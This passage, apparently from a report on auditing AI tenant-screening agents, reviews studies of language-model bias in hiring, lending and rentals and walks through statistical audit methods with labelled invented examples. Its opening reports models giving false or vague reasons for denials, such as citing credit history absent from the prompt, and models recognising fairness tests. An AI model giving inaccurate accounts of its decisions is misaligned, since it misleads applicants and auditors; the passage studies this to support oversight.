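A model may also mention a trait without using it. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' race from their names, then called race "irrelevant to financial underwriting". *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) found no strong correlation across five models between bias in the written reasoning and bias in the answers.

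Agarwal and colleagues found false explanations as well as omissions. The finance version of Llama often gave credit history as a reason for denial, although the prompt contained none. The neighborhood affected how often it did this. Among applications from Black neighborhoods in Georgia that the model denied in both versions, it cited credit history 52.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.9 percent when the neighborhood was white.

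Mistral approved applications from both kinds of neighborhood at nearly the same rate, but it gave different reasons for its denials. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason 51 percent of the time for the version with the real neighborhood and 8 percent of the time for the version with a white neighborhood. Comparing approval rates would not have revealed this difference. "Other" also gives applicants little to dispute, unlike a claim about their debts. Instructions to avoid discrimination made the gap in "Other" more common across the four models.

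These results mean that a landlord can catch some problems by reading an agent's written reasons, for example if it writes that it rejected someone for having a Muslim name or for an eviction that never happened. But if the reasons look fine, the landlord has learned very little about whether a protected trait affected the decision.

### Why the studies disagree

The main experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain their results.

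| Study | Models | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 and others | Stated race on mortgage applications | More denials for Black applicants |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models from 2024 and 2025 | Names or colleges on résumés | Gaps of up to 12 points, favoring Black candidates and women |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4.1 | Many details, in hiring, loans and admissions | Unmentioned race and gender effects of 1.5 to 6 points, favoring minorities and women |
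| Chupilkin | 18 recent models | Stated race and other traits | Rental ratings 1.6 points higher for Black applicants |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | Names | No significant gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Four small open models | Neighborhood on mortgage applications | Average gaps of 0.6 to 12 points against minority neighborhoods |

The models tested are one likely reason. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés each and found that the direction of racial discrimination shifted between models from 2023 and those from 2024. The timing is consistent with changes in how companies train models after the initial training on text, but doesn't prove that those changes caused the shift. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) had already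 found moderate racial and gender gaps in ratings of applicants for teaching jobs. Vohra and Ravikiran count it among the studies that found models favoring women and minorities.

Results also depend on how a test signals race. A company that trains its model to avoid racial discrimination will probably test it with names and stated races, since those are the obvious tests, and may pay less attention to neighborhoods or dialect. This could explain why some studies still find gaps against minority groups when they use indirect signals, though nobody has compared all these signals on the same current models and the same rental applications.

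Differences in the prompts explain some of the apparent conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and found no gap. Karvonen and Marks also found almost none with short prompts, and large gaps appeared only after they added details about the employer. The newer study doesn't show that current models would pass the harder test, which includes those details.

The format of the question can also affect the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, the first listed gained about 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial or gender group did. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them as ties. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Models might behave more carefully when a test is this obvious, but they also tied applications that differed only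 in a hobby, so the ties alone don't show that recognizing the test changed their behavior.

A model can also apply different standards to different groups even when their average scores are the same. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no significant average effect of freelancers' demographic traits on their scores. But the model penalized women more than men for poorly matching the client's industry or charging too little, and was more lenient with women on other points.

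A gap that favors Black applicants should not reassure a landlord, because the Fair Housing Act also forbids rejecting white applicants over their race. A model that favors Black applicants when their names signal race could still penalize people for living in a Black neighborhood.

### When the agent chooses what to look up

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers gave the model a complete file, but a tenant screening agent may have to assemble one itself. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes hiring agents that search databases and the web, decide which records belong to the same person and reconstruct a candidate's career. A screening agent could do the same with court records, old addresses and social media.

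How an agent searches can greatly change which people it finds. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), two agents received the same request to find people. One returned five people, none of whom were among the 46 that the other found. The study didn't concern discrimination.

Suppose a screening agent handles 200 applicants with Hispanic names and 200 with other names. In each group, 20 people have an old eviction case that the court dismissed. The agent searches court records for 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, and recommends rejecting anyone with a case it finds. If having a case doesn't affect the chance of being searched, the agent will recommend rejecting about 12 applicants with Hispanic names and six with other names.

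An auditor who changed only the names in the finished files would miss this discrimination, because it happened earlier, when the agent decided whom to search for. Changing the names wouldn't change the decisions, which depend on whether a file contains an eviction case.

Morla and colleagues seem to have made the only measurement close to this. In one part of their experiment, the model could ask for one more piece of information before deciding. In hiring, Claude Haiku asked in 17 percent of cases with Black women's names and 8 percent of cases with white women's names. With only 60 responses per group, a difference that large could easily arise by chance, and their statistical test found no significant effect. The model never received the information it asked for and had to decide without it, so the experiment couldn't measure how a search changes a decision.

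No published experiment appears to have measured whether a working agent searches for different records depending on an applicant's race or another protected trait. To test this, an auditor would have to run the agent from the beginning under each name and log every search. The auditor would also have to allow for matching errors like those in the RealPage case, because changing a name can change which strangers' records come back. If the agent runs more searches for Maria Garcia than for someone with a rare surname, the agent is at fault, but if it runs the same searches and receives more criminal records for Garcia, the fault lies in the database or its matching rules.

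## Measuring a disparity and tracing it to its inputs

Experiments that change one detail in a file do not measure how an agent treats the people who actually apply, whose debts, addresses and vouchers differ along with their names. An audit can measure this in six steps:

1. Fix the decision and the version of the agent.
2. Assemble a realistic pool of applicants.
3. Run each file several times.
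4. Compare approval rates between groups.
5. Trace any gap to the inputs that produce it.
6. Search for another version that does the same job with a smaller gap.

An invented example illustrates the steps. Last year a landlord's screening agent handled 2,000 applications for similar apartments in one complex, half from group A and half from group B. It approved 720 applicants from group A and 560 from group B, so the approval ratio is 0.56 / 0.72 = 0.78. The landlord followed every recommendation, and everyone the agent approved moved in. Applicants gave their race on a form that the agent never saw.

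### Setting up the test

The auditor first decides what counts as an approval. If the agent approved 560 people in group B but asked 200 of them for a double deposit, counting those 200 as ordinary approvals would hide part of the disparity. In the example, only approval on the standard terms counts. The auditor also records the model's version, the landlord's prompt, any instructions the screening company added, and the databases the agent can search, because changing any of these can change the results. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

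Real applications make the best test files because they preserve how debts, income and addresses vary with race. Invented files often give every group the same finances, which removes the correlations that turn an input into a proxy. However, real past applications leave out anyone a leasing chatbot turned away before they applied. The sample can include equal numbers from both groups even if group B is a small minority of applicants, because the ratio compares rates within each group.

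The auditor then runs each file several times to measure how often decisions change by chance. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word each time, but Vohra and Ravikiran note that this does not guarantee identical answers. If 80 of the 2,000 files get a different decision on the second run, the noise level for later tests is 4 percent. If the auditor changes the applicants' names and 4 percent of decisions change, about equally in both directions, the names probably had no effect.

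It also helps to check that the audit can detect a disparity of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in their own data to test this. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the smaller estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. A landlord could do something similar by telling a copy of the agent to penalize one harmless detail, then checking whether the auditor detects the penalty.

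### Comparing the groups

The gap between the two approval rates is 16 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, since a different year would have brought different applicants. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a gap is:

(*a* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

Here *a* and *b* are the approval rates of groups A and B, and *n* is the number of applicants in each group. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies from sample to sample. With the landlord's numbers, the formula gives:

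0.16 ± 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000 + 0.56 × 0.44/1,000) = 0.16 ± 0.04

The interval therefore runs from about 12 to 20 points, so chance alone is a very poor explanation of the gap. With the same approval rates but only 100 applicants per group, it would run from 3 to 29 points. In the original sample, the interval for the ratio is about 0.73 to 0.83. If the landlord's lawyers wanted a ratio of at least 0.80, they could not determine from this sample whether the landlord had met that target.

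If the auditor ran each file five times, there would be 10,000 decisions but still only 2,000 applicants. Entering all 10,000 into the formula would shrink the interval to between 14 and 18 points, which would overstate the precision because the five runs of one file all concern the same person. A simple solution is to count only the first run, since a real applicant gets only one, and to use the others to measure noise.

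### Estimating race from surname and address

A landlord often has no record of applicants' race. Lenders have the same problem, and many of them use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the formula, which in its simplest form is:

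P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(address | race) × P(race)

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and group B makes up 20 percent of the population. The odds that a random person belongs to group B are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An applicant's surname is four times as common in group B as in group A, and people in group B are 1.5 times as likely as people in group A to live in her neighborhood. The odds that she belongs to group B are therefore 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60 percent.

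Multiplying the numbers like this assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true. For example, McCartan and colleagues point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

Even accurate probabilities of group membership can produce a badly wrong estimate of a disparity. Suppose 1,000 of the landlord's applicants each have an 80 percent estimated probability of belonging to group B, and 800 of them do. Another 1,000 each have a 20 percent probability, and 200 of them do. The agent approves 72 percent of group A and 56 percent of group B, and these rates don't vary with surname or address within either group. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race could assign each person to the likelier group or count each person partly in both groups, weighted by probability.

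| Method | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 72.0% | 56.0% | 16.0 points | 0.78 |
| Assign to the likelier group | 68.8% | 59.2% | 9.6 points | 0.86 |
| Weight by probability | 66.9% | 61.1% | 5.8 points | 0.91 |

Both methods understate the gap because each estimated group includes some members of the other. The confidence interval does not account for this error, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

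The same thing happens in real data. McCartan and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, where people state their race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but the weighting method put it at 24.1. For small business loan applications, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports an approval gap of 1.4 points with the weighting method and 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images.

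Assigning everyone to the likelier group can also overstate the gap. Suppose the agent looks only at addresses and approves 50 percent of applicants in the mostly-B set and 80 percent in the mostly-A set. The true gap between the groups is 18 points, but this method gives 30. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) links the overestimates in earlier studies to differences between places, and warns that results are very sensitive to the cutoff for assigning people to a group.

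McCartan and colleagues developed a correction that raised their North Carolina estimate to 48.5 points, much closer to the true value. The correction assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname does not predict the outcome. Tenant screening can violate this assumption, because loose matching wrongly links more criminal records to people with common surnames.

BISG also works less well for younger people, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), and many renters are young. It cannot estimate disability, so it would not have helped anyone check how a screening product treated disabled applicants like Mikhail Arroyo. Asking applicants directly, on a form that only the auditor sees, is better if enough people answer.

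### Why swapping names can find nothing

Suppose the auditor next tests whether the agent reacts to names. The auditor runs every file once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, and changes nothing else.

| | 1,000 files from group A | 1,000 files from group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a group A name | 720 approved | 560 approved |
| With a group B name | 720 approved | 560 approved |

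Changing the name does not change the results for either set of files, but the files from group B still do 16 points worse. The agent in this example penalizes unpaid debts of every kind, and changing a person's name does not change their debts. Like the paired tests of leasing chatbots, a name swap cannot detect a rule that applies to everyone but hurts one group more.

Swapping names can also change more than race. Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names in their experiment without showing them an application. The models labeled people with the Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70 and 100 percent of ratings, compared with at most 10 percent for the Black and white names. An agent that reacted to those Hispanic names might be reacting to immigration status.

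Removing names altogether does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which résumés still revealed people's group identity after researchers removed identifying details.

### Replacing an input

To get closer to the cause, the auditor can use ablation, which means removing or replacing one input, running the files again and measuring how the decisions change. Here the auditor suspects that the debts contribute to the disparity, so she removes credit cards, medical bills and car loans from the test files but keeps unpaid rent and money owed to former landlords. The agent now approves 725 applicants from group A and 660 from group B. The ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.91, and the gap falls from 16 points to 6.5.

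The same people appear in both tests, so the auditor can count the decisions that changed. In group B, 110 people gain approval and 10 lose it. In group A, 30 gain approval and 25 lose it, perhaps because a long record of repaid car loans had helped those 25. These counts give a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 12 points for the reduction in the gap, so the reduction is clearly larger than the noise.

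With a language model, replacing an input is usually better than deleting it. An agent might treat a file with no debt section as suspicious, and the auditor would then measure its reaction to the missing section rather than to the debts. As a control, the auditor can reformat the debt section without changing its contents. If that also changes many decisions, the agent is partly responding to the layout.

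### When two inputs carry the same information

Ablation can fail when another input contains the information the auditor removed. The landlord's files contain both a list of debts and a credit score that reflects them. The result above came from changing both. If the auditor had changed only one, he or she would have found very little.

| Change to the files | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
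|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 560 | 0.78 |
| Remove the credit score only | 721 | 565 | 0.78 |
| List only rental debts, keep the credit score | 722 | 570 | 0.79 |
| List only rental debts, remove the credit score | 725 | 660 | 0.91 |

An auditor who tried the two changes separately would probably conclude that neither the score nor the debts mattered much. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) makes the same point about two perfectly correlated inputs, which would appear unimportant in an ablation study however useful they are. The problem can involve many inputs. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) found a proxy made up of 58 of a model's 90 inputs, and exempting any one input made little difference because related inputs formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

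The auditor can group inputs by meaning and change a whole group at once, such as everything about debts, including any mention of them in letters and emails. Testing every combination of inputs is not practical because a file with 40 inputs has 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three.

Despite this weakness, removing one input at a time is common practice. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Most said their main way to reduce a disparity was to drop one input and retrain the model. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models.

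### Predicting the group from an input

A different test measures how well an input predicts which group a person belongs to. It requires no data on unpaid rent, unlike a test of whether the input still predicts the outcome within each group.

Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, argues in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that average measures can miss an input that identifies only a few people. Suppose 40 of the landlord's 2,000 files list a debt to one neighborhood clinic, and 38 of those applicants belong to group B. The correlation between having this debt and belonging to group B is only 0.13, because the other 1,960 files don't list the debt. But an agent could still use the debt to single out those 38 people almost perfectly. Sharma therefore looks for the value or range of an input with the highest concentration of one group.

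Sharma measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the detail's frequency inside the group by its frequency outside. For the clinic, this is (38/1,000) / (2/1,000) = 19. Because half the applicants belong to group B, a ratio of 19 means that 95 percent of people with the detail are in the group. If the group made up only 3 percent of applicants, the same ratio would mean that about 37 percent are. A fixed cutoff of 95 percent would therefore require far stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones.

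Checking many details will produce false alarms, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) also notes. If a detail has nothing to do with race and appears in ten files, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least nine come from group B. An auditor who checks 500 such details can expect about five false alarms. Using estimated race causes the opposite problem. It blurs the groups and makes real proxies look weaker, so Sharma suggests lowering the threshold.

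An input that predicts the group may not affect decisions. The agent might ignore the clinic, for example. An input can also cause a disparity while predicting the group only modestly. Suppose unpaid debts unrelated to rent appear in 80 files from group A and 200 from group B. They are only 2.5 times as common in group B, compared with 19 times for the clinic, yet they account for most of the 16-point gap. This test is therefore better at finding inputs that could stand in for race than at finding the cause of a disparate impact.

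### Adding a missing fact

None of these tests would reveal a fact missing from the files. After the change to rental debts, the landlord still has a gap of 6.5 points, with an interval of about 2.5 to 10.5. The auditor talks to some rejected applicants and learns that several have housing vouchers, which the application form had no question about. Among all applicants, 60 in group A and 180 in group B have one.

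The auditor adds a sentence to each of those files stating how much of the rent the housing agency will pay, then runs the files again. The agent approves 735 applicants from group A and 705 from group B, a ratio of 0.96. The remaining gap is 3 points, with an interval from about −1 to 7, so the true gap could be zero or several points.

The auditor should also add an unrelated sentence of similar length to the same files, to check whether the extra text alone changed the decisions. If the agent had treated a voucher as a sign of risk, approvals would have fallen instead, and the landlord would have learned that adding the voucher to the form was not enough.

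The order of the changes affects how much of the gap each one seems to explain. If the auditor had added the vouchers first, they might have made less difference, because the agent would still have rejected many voucher holders over their credit card debts. An audit should report the results of the changes separately and together, instead of assigning each input a fixed share of the gap.

### Rejected applicants have no rent record

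The version that counts only rental debts has a smaller gap, but it qualifies as a less discriminatory alternative only if it also protects the landlord's rental income.

The landlord can check this only for people who became tenants. Suppose 100 of the 1,280 people the current agent approved, or 7.8 percent, left rent unpaid.

| | Applicants | Left rent unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions approve | 1,245 | 91 (7.3%) |
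| Only the current version approves | 35 | 9 (26%) |
| Only the rental-debt version approves | 140 | Unknown |
| Neither approves | 580 | Unknown |

The first two rows are encouraging, because the 35 tenants whom the new version would reject were much worse at paying rent. But nobody knows how well the 140 newly approved people would have paid. Among all 1,385 people the new version approves, the share who leave rent unpaid would stay at or below the current 7.8 percent if no more than 17 of the 140, or 12 percent, did so. If half of the 140 did, the share would be 11.6 percent.

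Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It affects any claim about how accurate a screening product is. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the approval ratio is unaffected, since it requires only the decisions and each person's group. One lender in the study by Black and colleagues considered a model low risk if its predictions did not widen the past gap in defaults between groups. Past defaults come only from people who got loans, so that comparison leaves out everyone the lender had turned down.

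Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes, a practice known as "reject inference". They might use the records of similar people who were accepted to predict how rejected applicants would have behaved, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. This is reasonable if the two groups are similar. It is much less reliable if the agent rejected nearly everyone with large medical debts, because there would be few tenants with such debts to base the estimates on.

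Better evidence requires accepting some people the current agent would reject. Suppose the landlord accepts 70 applicants next year, chosen at random from those the current agent would reject but the new version approves, and five leave rent unpaid. The unpaid rate would be 7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 16 percent, so the landlord still couldn't tell whether the true rate is below 12 percent. A screening company could get a more precise answer by combining results from many buildings.

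### Searching for alternatives

So far the auditor has tried one idea at a time, but a company can also retrain a score many times or test many prompts and compare the results. This can work because models with the same overall accuracy often make different mistakes, and some reject fewer people from a protected group.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines a less discriminatory algorithm as a model that can reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in approvals. The definition requires a projection because past data alone can make an absurd rule look perfect. For example, a rule could approve all and only the past tenants who paid, then approve all of this year's applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it would not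 help a landlord choose tenants.

A milder version of this problem arises in any search. Suppose the landlord tests 30 prompts, each on a different random sample of 500 people from each group, and every prompt has a true gap of 16 points. By chance, the prompt with the smallest measured gap will appear to have a gap of about 10 points. Using the same applications for every prompt reduces this error but does not eliminate it. The landlord should choose a prompt on one set of applications and measure its gap on another.

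Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search of this kind. They trained 100 similar models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and checked it on new data. On a large public income dataset, the search reduced the gap by about 1 point for one type of model, while slightly improving its predictions, and by 4.5 points for another type. On a small German credit dataset, they found no significant improvement. Even when the search worked, the chosen model often turned out not to be the best of the 100. They reasonably conclude that courts should not punish a company merely for rejecting a model that later looks fairer.

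*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more thorough search method. It looks for the linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) with the smallest gap between groups, while limiting how often the model rejects people who would have repaid and how often it accepts people who would not. The method can find a better model or prove that no linear model with those inputs meets the limits. It found an alternative in all 18 tests, which used three datasets, although half the tests allowed each error rate to rise by half a percentage point. In one test, the gap in wrongful rejections between people with short and long credit files fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. The improvements held up on new data in 15 of the 18 tests.

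A company also needs to know when it can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes training more models until the expected improvement from the next one is no longer worth its cost. The method calculates an upper limit on that improvement, which the company could show to a court. On public data about credit, income and mortgages, the expected improvement fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. The paper cautions that industry models use far more data, so the number of models could be different.

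They suggest that developers could use the same method to choose among randomly sampled prompts. For a screening agent, the landlord would have to draw prompts from a list fixed in advance, rather than write each new prompt by editing the last one, as people usually do. The method does not yet cover a search in which earlier results guide later attempts.

The law does not specify how close an alternative model's performance must be to the original's. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some institutions accept a model within one or two percentage points. Black and colleagues found that others accept no loss, even though some of them let a model's performance slip by several percent before retraining it. This choice can decide whether an alternative qualifies. If the hypothetical landlord insists on the current rate of unpaid rent, at most 17 of the 140 newly approved people can fail to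 pay, compared with 31 if the landlord accepts a rate one percentage point higher.

A plaintiff who has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists usually has less information than the company. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should therefore have a duty to make reasonable efforts to search for one. That seems fair for a company that already trains and tests many models, but a landlord with 20 apartments has too few applicants to compare models.

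The greatest limitation is that a search covers only the options someone gives it. If the files don't record vouchers, no amount of retraining would produce a score that counts them.

### Using race to choose a model

A search for alternatives compares outcomes by race, so some object that adjusting a model based on that comparison is itself disparate treatment. HUD similarly argued that disparate impact rules seem to require the conduct they forbid.

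How the company uses race makes a large difference. If it gave group B a lower cutoff, two people with identical files could get different decisions because of their race, which is the clearest case of disparate treatment. The company can instead use race only during development. Sharma proposes using data on group membership to adjust a suspicious input, but the finished model never receives that data. The company can also train several models without race data and use race only to compare their results.

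Many lenders are wary of all these methods. Black and colleagues found that some keep racial data from the people who build their models. One engineer described developers who had to change a model without seeing the analysis of what was wrong with it. Another institution lets developers check a model for bias but limits the number of checks, because someone who ran 150 versions could effectively recover the racial data and tune the model to it. Other lenders are comfortable using racial data to choose among finished models. The researchers disagree with the view that companies may never use such data in development, but they do not argue the legal point. The people they interviewed said regulators have generally accepted the cautious approach.

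In the hypothetical example, the version with rental debts would have rejected 25 applicants in group A whom the current version approved. One of them could argue that the landlord changed the rule because of race. The landlord could answer that the same rule applies to everyone and that rental debts are better evidence of whether someone will pay rent. The payment records give the second claim some support, since 26 percent of the tenants whom only the current version approves left rent unpaid.

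## Auditing the records, reasons and human review around the model

A landlord could choose the model with the smallest gap between groups and still reject people wrongly. The agent might attach a stranger's eviction to an applicant or give a false reason for a rejection, and the leasing office might pass along every recommendation without reading it. Testing the model alone would miss these problems, so the auditor has to test the whole system as the landlord uses it.

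### What belongs in the audit

Two landlords can buy the same agent and get different results. Suppose the agent scores applicants from 0 to 100. The first landlord accepts anyone above 60, which lets in 90 percent of group A and 85 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.94. The second sets the cutoff at 75, which lets in 50 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.70. An audit of only the first landlord's decisions would miss the larger disparity among the second landlord's applicants.

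Besides the model, its instructions and its databases, the audit should therefore cover:

- the rules for matching records to people
- the cutoffs and default settings, since many landlords will never change a default
- the people who review recommendations, and what they can see

### Replaying one decision

Suppose Ruth complains in June about a rejection in March. By then the company may have updated the model, the landlord may have reworded the prompt, and a court may have sealed an old eviction case. Running her file again would test a different system. To reconstruct the original decision, the auditor needs a log containing:

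1. the application and every document the agent read, as they were in March
2. the model version, its settings and the full text of its instructions
3. every search the agent made, including those that found nothing, and everything that came back
4. which identifying details in each record matched Ruth's and which did not
5. any score and cutoff, the recommendation and the stated reasons
6. what the reviewer saw, decided and changed

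The third item would show whether an agent searches court records more often for applicants with Hispanic names. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed system for recording what AI agents claim and where each claim came from, makes the same argument about hiring tools. A rejected candidate needs this evidence to contest a decision, and without it an auditor has to reconstruct the scores afterward.

Because the model's answers can vary, the auditor runs the March version 20 times on Ruth's application. If it rejects her 19 times, the original result was typical. If it rejects her 11 times, the result was close to a coin toss, and a person should have decided her application.

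### Planting a stranger's record

A language model could catch some matching errors like those alleged against RealPage by detecting a birth date or address that doesn't match the applicant's. The auditor checks whether it does by adding other people's records to test files.

For example, an applicant named Maria Garcia was born in May 1990 and has always lived in Ohio. The auditor adds to her file a Nevada eviction judgment against a Maria L. Garcia born in 1978. The agent should recognize that the record belongs to someone else and disregard it. An agent that ignored every record would also pass, so the test needs some files with the applicant's own records and some with records that could belong to either the applicant or someone else.

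| Record in the file | Correct response | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly someone else's | Reject the match | 300 of 300 files |
| Clearly the applicant's | Accept the match | At least 285 of 300 |
| Impossible to tell | Ask a person to check | At least 285 of 300 |

The pass marks are illustrative, since the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets no maximum error rate. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 files, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate on similar files is below about 1 percent. The agent might reject the match but still mark the applicant down, so the auditor should also check that adding the stranger's record doesn't change recommendations more often than rerunning the file unchanged does.

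If the agent searches for records itself, the auditor should plant the records in a test copy of the database too. Otherwise the auditor would miss mistakes the agent makes when it chooses among search results.

### Changing the stated reason

Suppose the agent rejects an applicant named Daniel, and the stated reason is that his income of $4,200 a month is less than three times the $1,500 rent. The auditor raises his income to $4,600, edits his pay stubs to match, and runs the file again. If the agent still rejects him, low income was not the real reason, or not the only one.

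The auditor could do this with 200 rejected files, fixing every problem the agent cited in each file, because any one of them might be enough for a rejection. A reasonable pass mark is that at least 180 of the rejections become approvals. As a control, the auditor changes a harmless detail that the agent didn't mention, such as an employer's phone number. This should change no more decisions than rerunning the files unchanged.

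An agent can pass this test and still apply a double standard. Suppose it requires an income of $4,500 from most applicants but $5,000 from anyone with a housing voucher. If the auditor raises a voucher holder's income to $5,100, the rejection becomes an approval, so the stated reason appears accurate. To detect the double standard, the auditor has to raise the income $100 at a time, with and without the voucher in the file, and compare the incomes at which the decision changes. The agent fails if it consistently requires a higher income with the voucher. One of the mortgage experiments measured the same kind of difference in credit scores.

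### How far people defer to scores

Companies often answer concerns about automated screening by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on how likely that person is to notice a bad recommendation.

The most relevant experiment is by Wonyoung So (2022), in *Which Information Matters?*, who recruited 209 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All of them said they were landlords. Each judged 25 invented screening reports, for 5,225 decisions in total, and could accept the applicant, accept with a deposit, or reject. One group saw only whether a record existed. Another saw the details of each record. The last group saw a risk score of low, mid or high, and had to click a link for the details. Converting the odds in the paper to percentages gives these approximate acceptance rates, with or without a deposit:

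| Applicant's history | Record's existence only | Full details | Risk score, details behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Eviction case without an eviction order, misdemeanor, or charge without a conviction ("mid") | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| Eviction order, felony conviction or sex offense ("high") | 73% | 60% | 39% |

The details barely helped applicants in the middle row, even though courts had dismissed some of their eviction cases. Landlords were less likely to accept applicants when they saw a score. This is good evidence that scores influence landlords, but it doesn't show that landlords follow wrong scores, because the scores in the experiment matched the records. Some of the drop may have come from hiding the details behind a link. For mid-risk reports, the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant for criminal records but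 not for evictions.

TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024) surveyed about 400 California landlords and found that almost two-thirds received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Most landlords also get the underlying records, but the survey found that they often rely more on the score. About 87 percent of the participants managed ten or fewer units, so the results may not apply to a company like WinnResidential.

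People will also follow a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people complete a total of 1,526 hiring exercises, choosing three of five résumés to advance in each. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time. However, the main candidates were about equally qualified, and participants might have resisted advice to choose someone plainly worse.

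The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a real college admissions cycle. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models that scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw only one of each applicant's two scores, chosen at random. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised these applicants' chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be luck.

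The true effect could still be as large as about 1.1 percentage points, which would increase these applicants' chances by roughly a quarter, because only about 4 percent of them got in. The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read as well as the score, whereas the leasing agent who turned away Mikhail Arroyo had only the words "Record(s) Found". The university used the score to direct the officers' attention, not to recommend a decision.

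Reviewers can reduce bias without eliminating it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, a measure of gender fairness rose from at most 0.699 for the AI's recommendations alone to 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. Recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions about housing assistance in Allegheny County moved closer to a new algorithm's scores after its introduction. The scores were distributed similarly across racial groups, but there was no evidence that the racial gap in who got help had narrowed.

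### Testing the reviewers

With results this mixed, a landlord can't assume that its own reviewers catch mistakes. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because heavy workloads, missing information or a badly timed approval step can weaken it.

The obvious measure, the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse (the override rate), can be very misleading on its own. Suppose two reviewers each see 200 recommendations, 20 of which the auditor has made wrong.

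| | Wrong recommendations reversed | Correct recommendations reversed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 18 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 10% |
| Second reviewer | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 10% |

The second reviewer is no better than someone who reverses one in ten recommendations at random. The auditor should therefore report both how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point participants with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

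A reasonable pass mark is reversing at least 80 percent of the wrong recommendations and no more than 5 percent of the correct ones. Even the first reviewer's result is imprecise, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 70 to 97 percent. Judging a leasing office on its combined results makes more sense than disciplining one employee over a few files.

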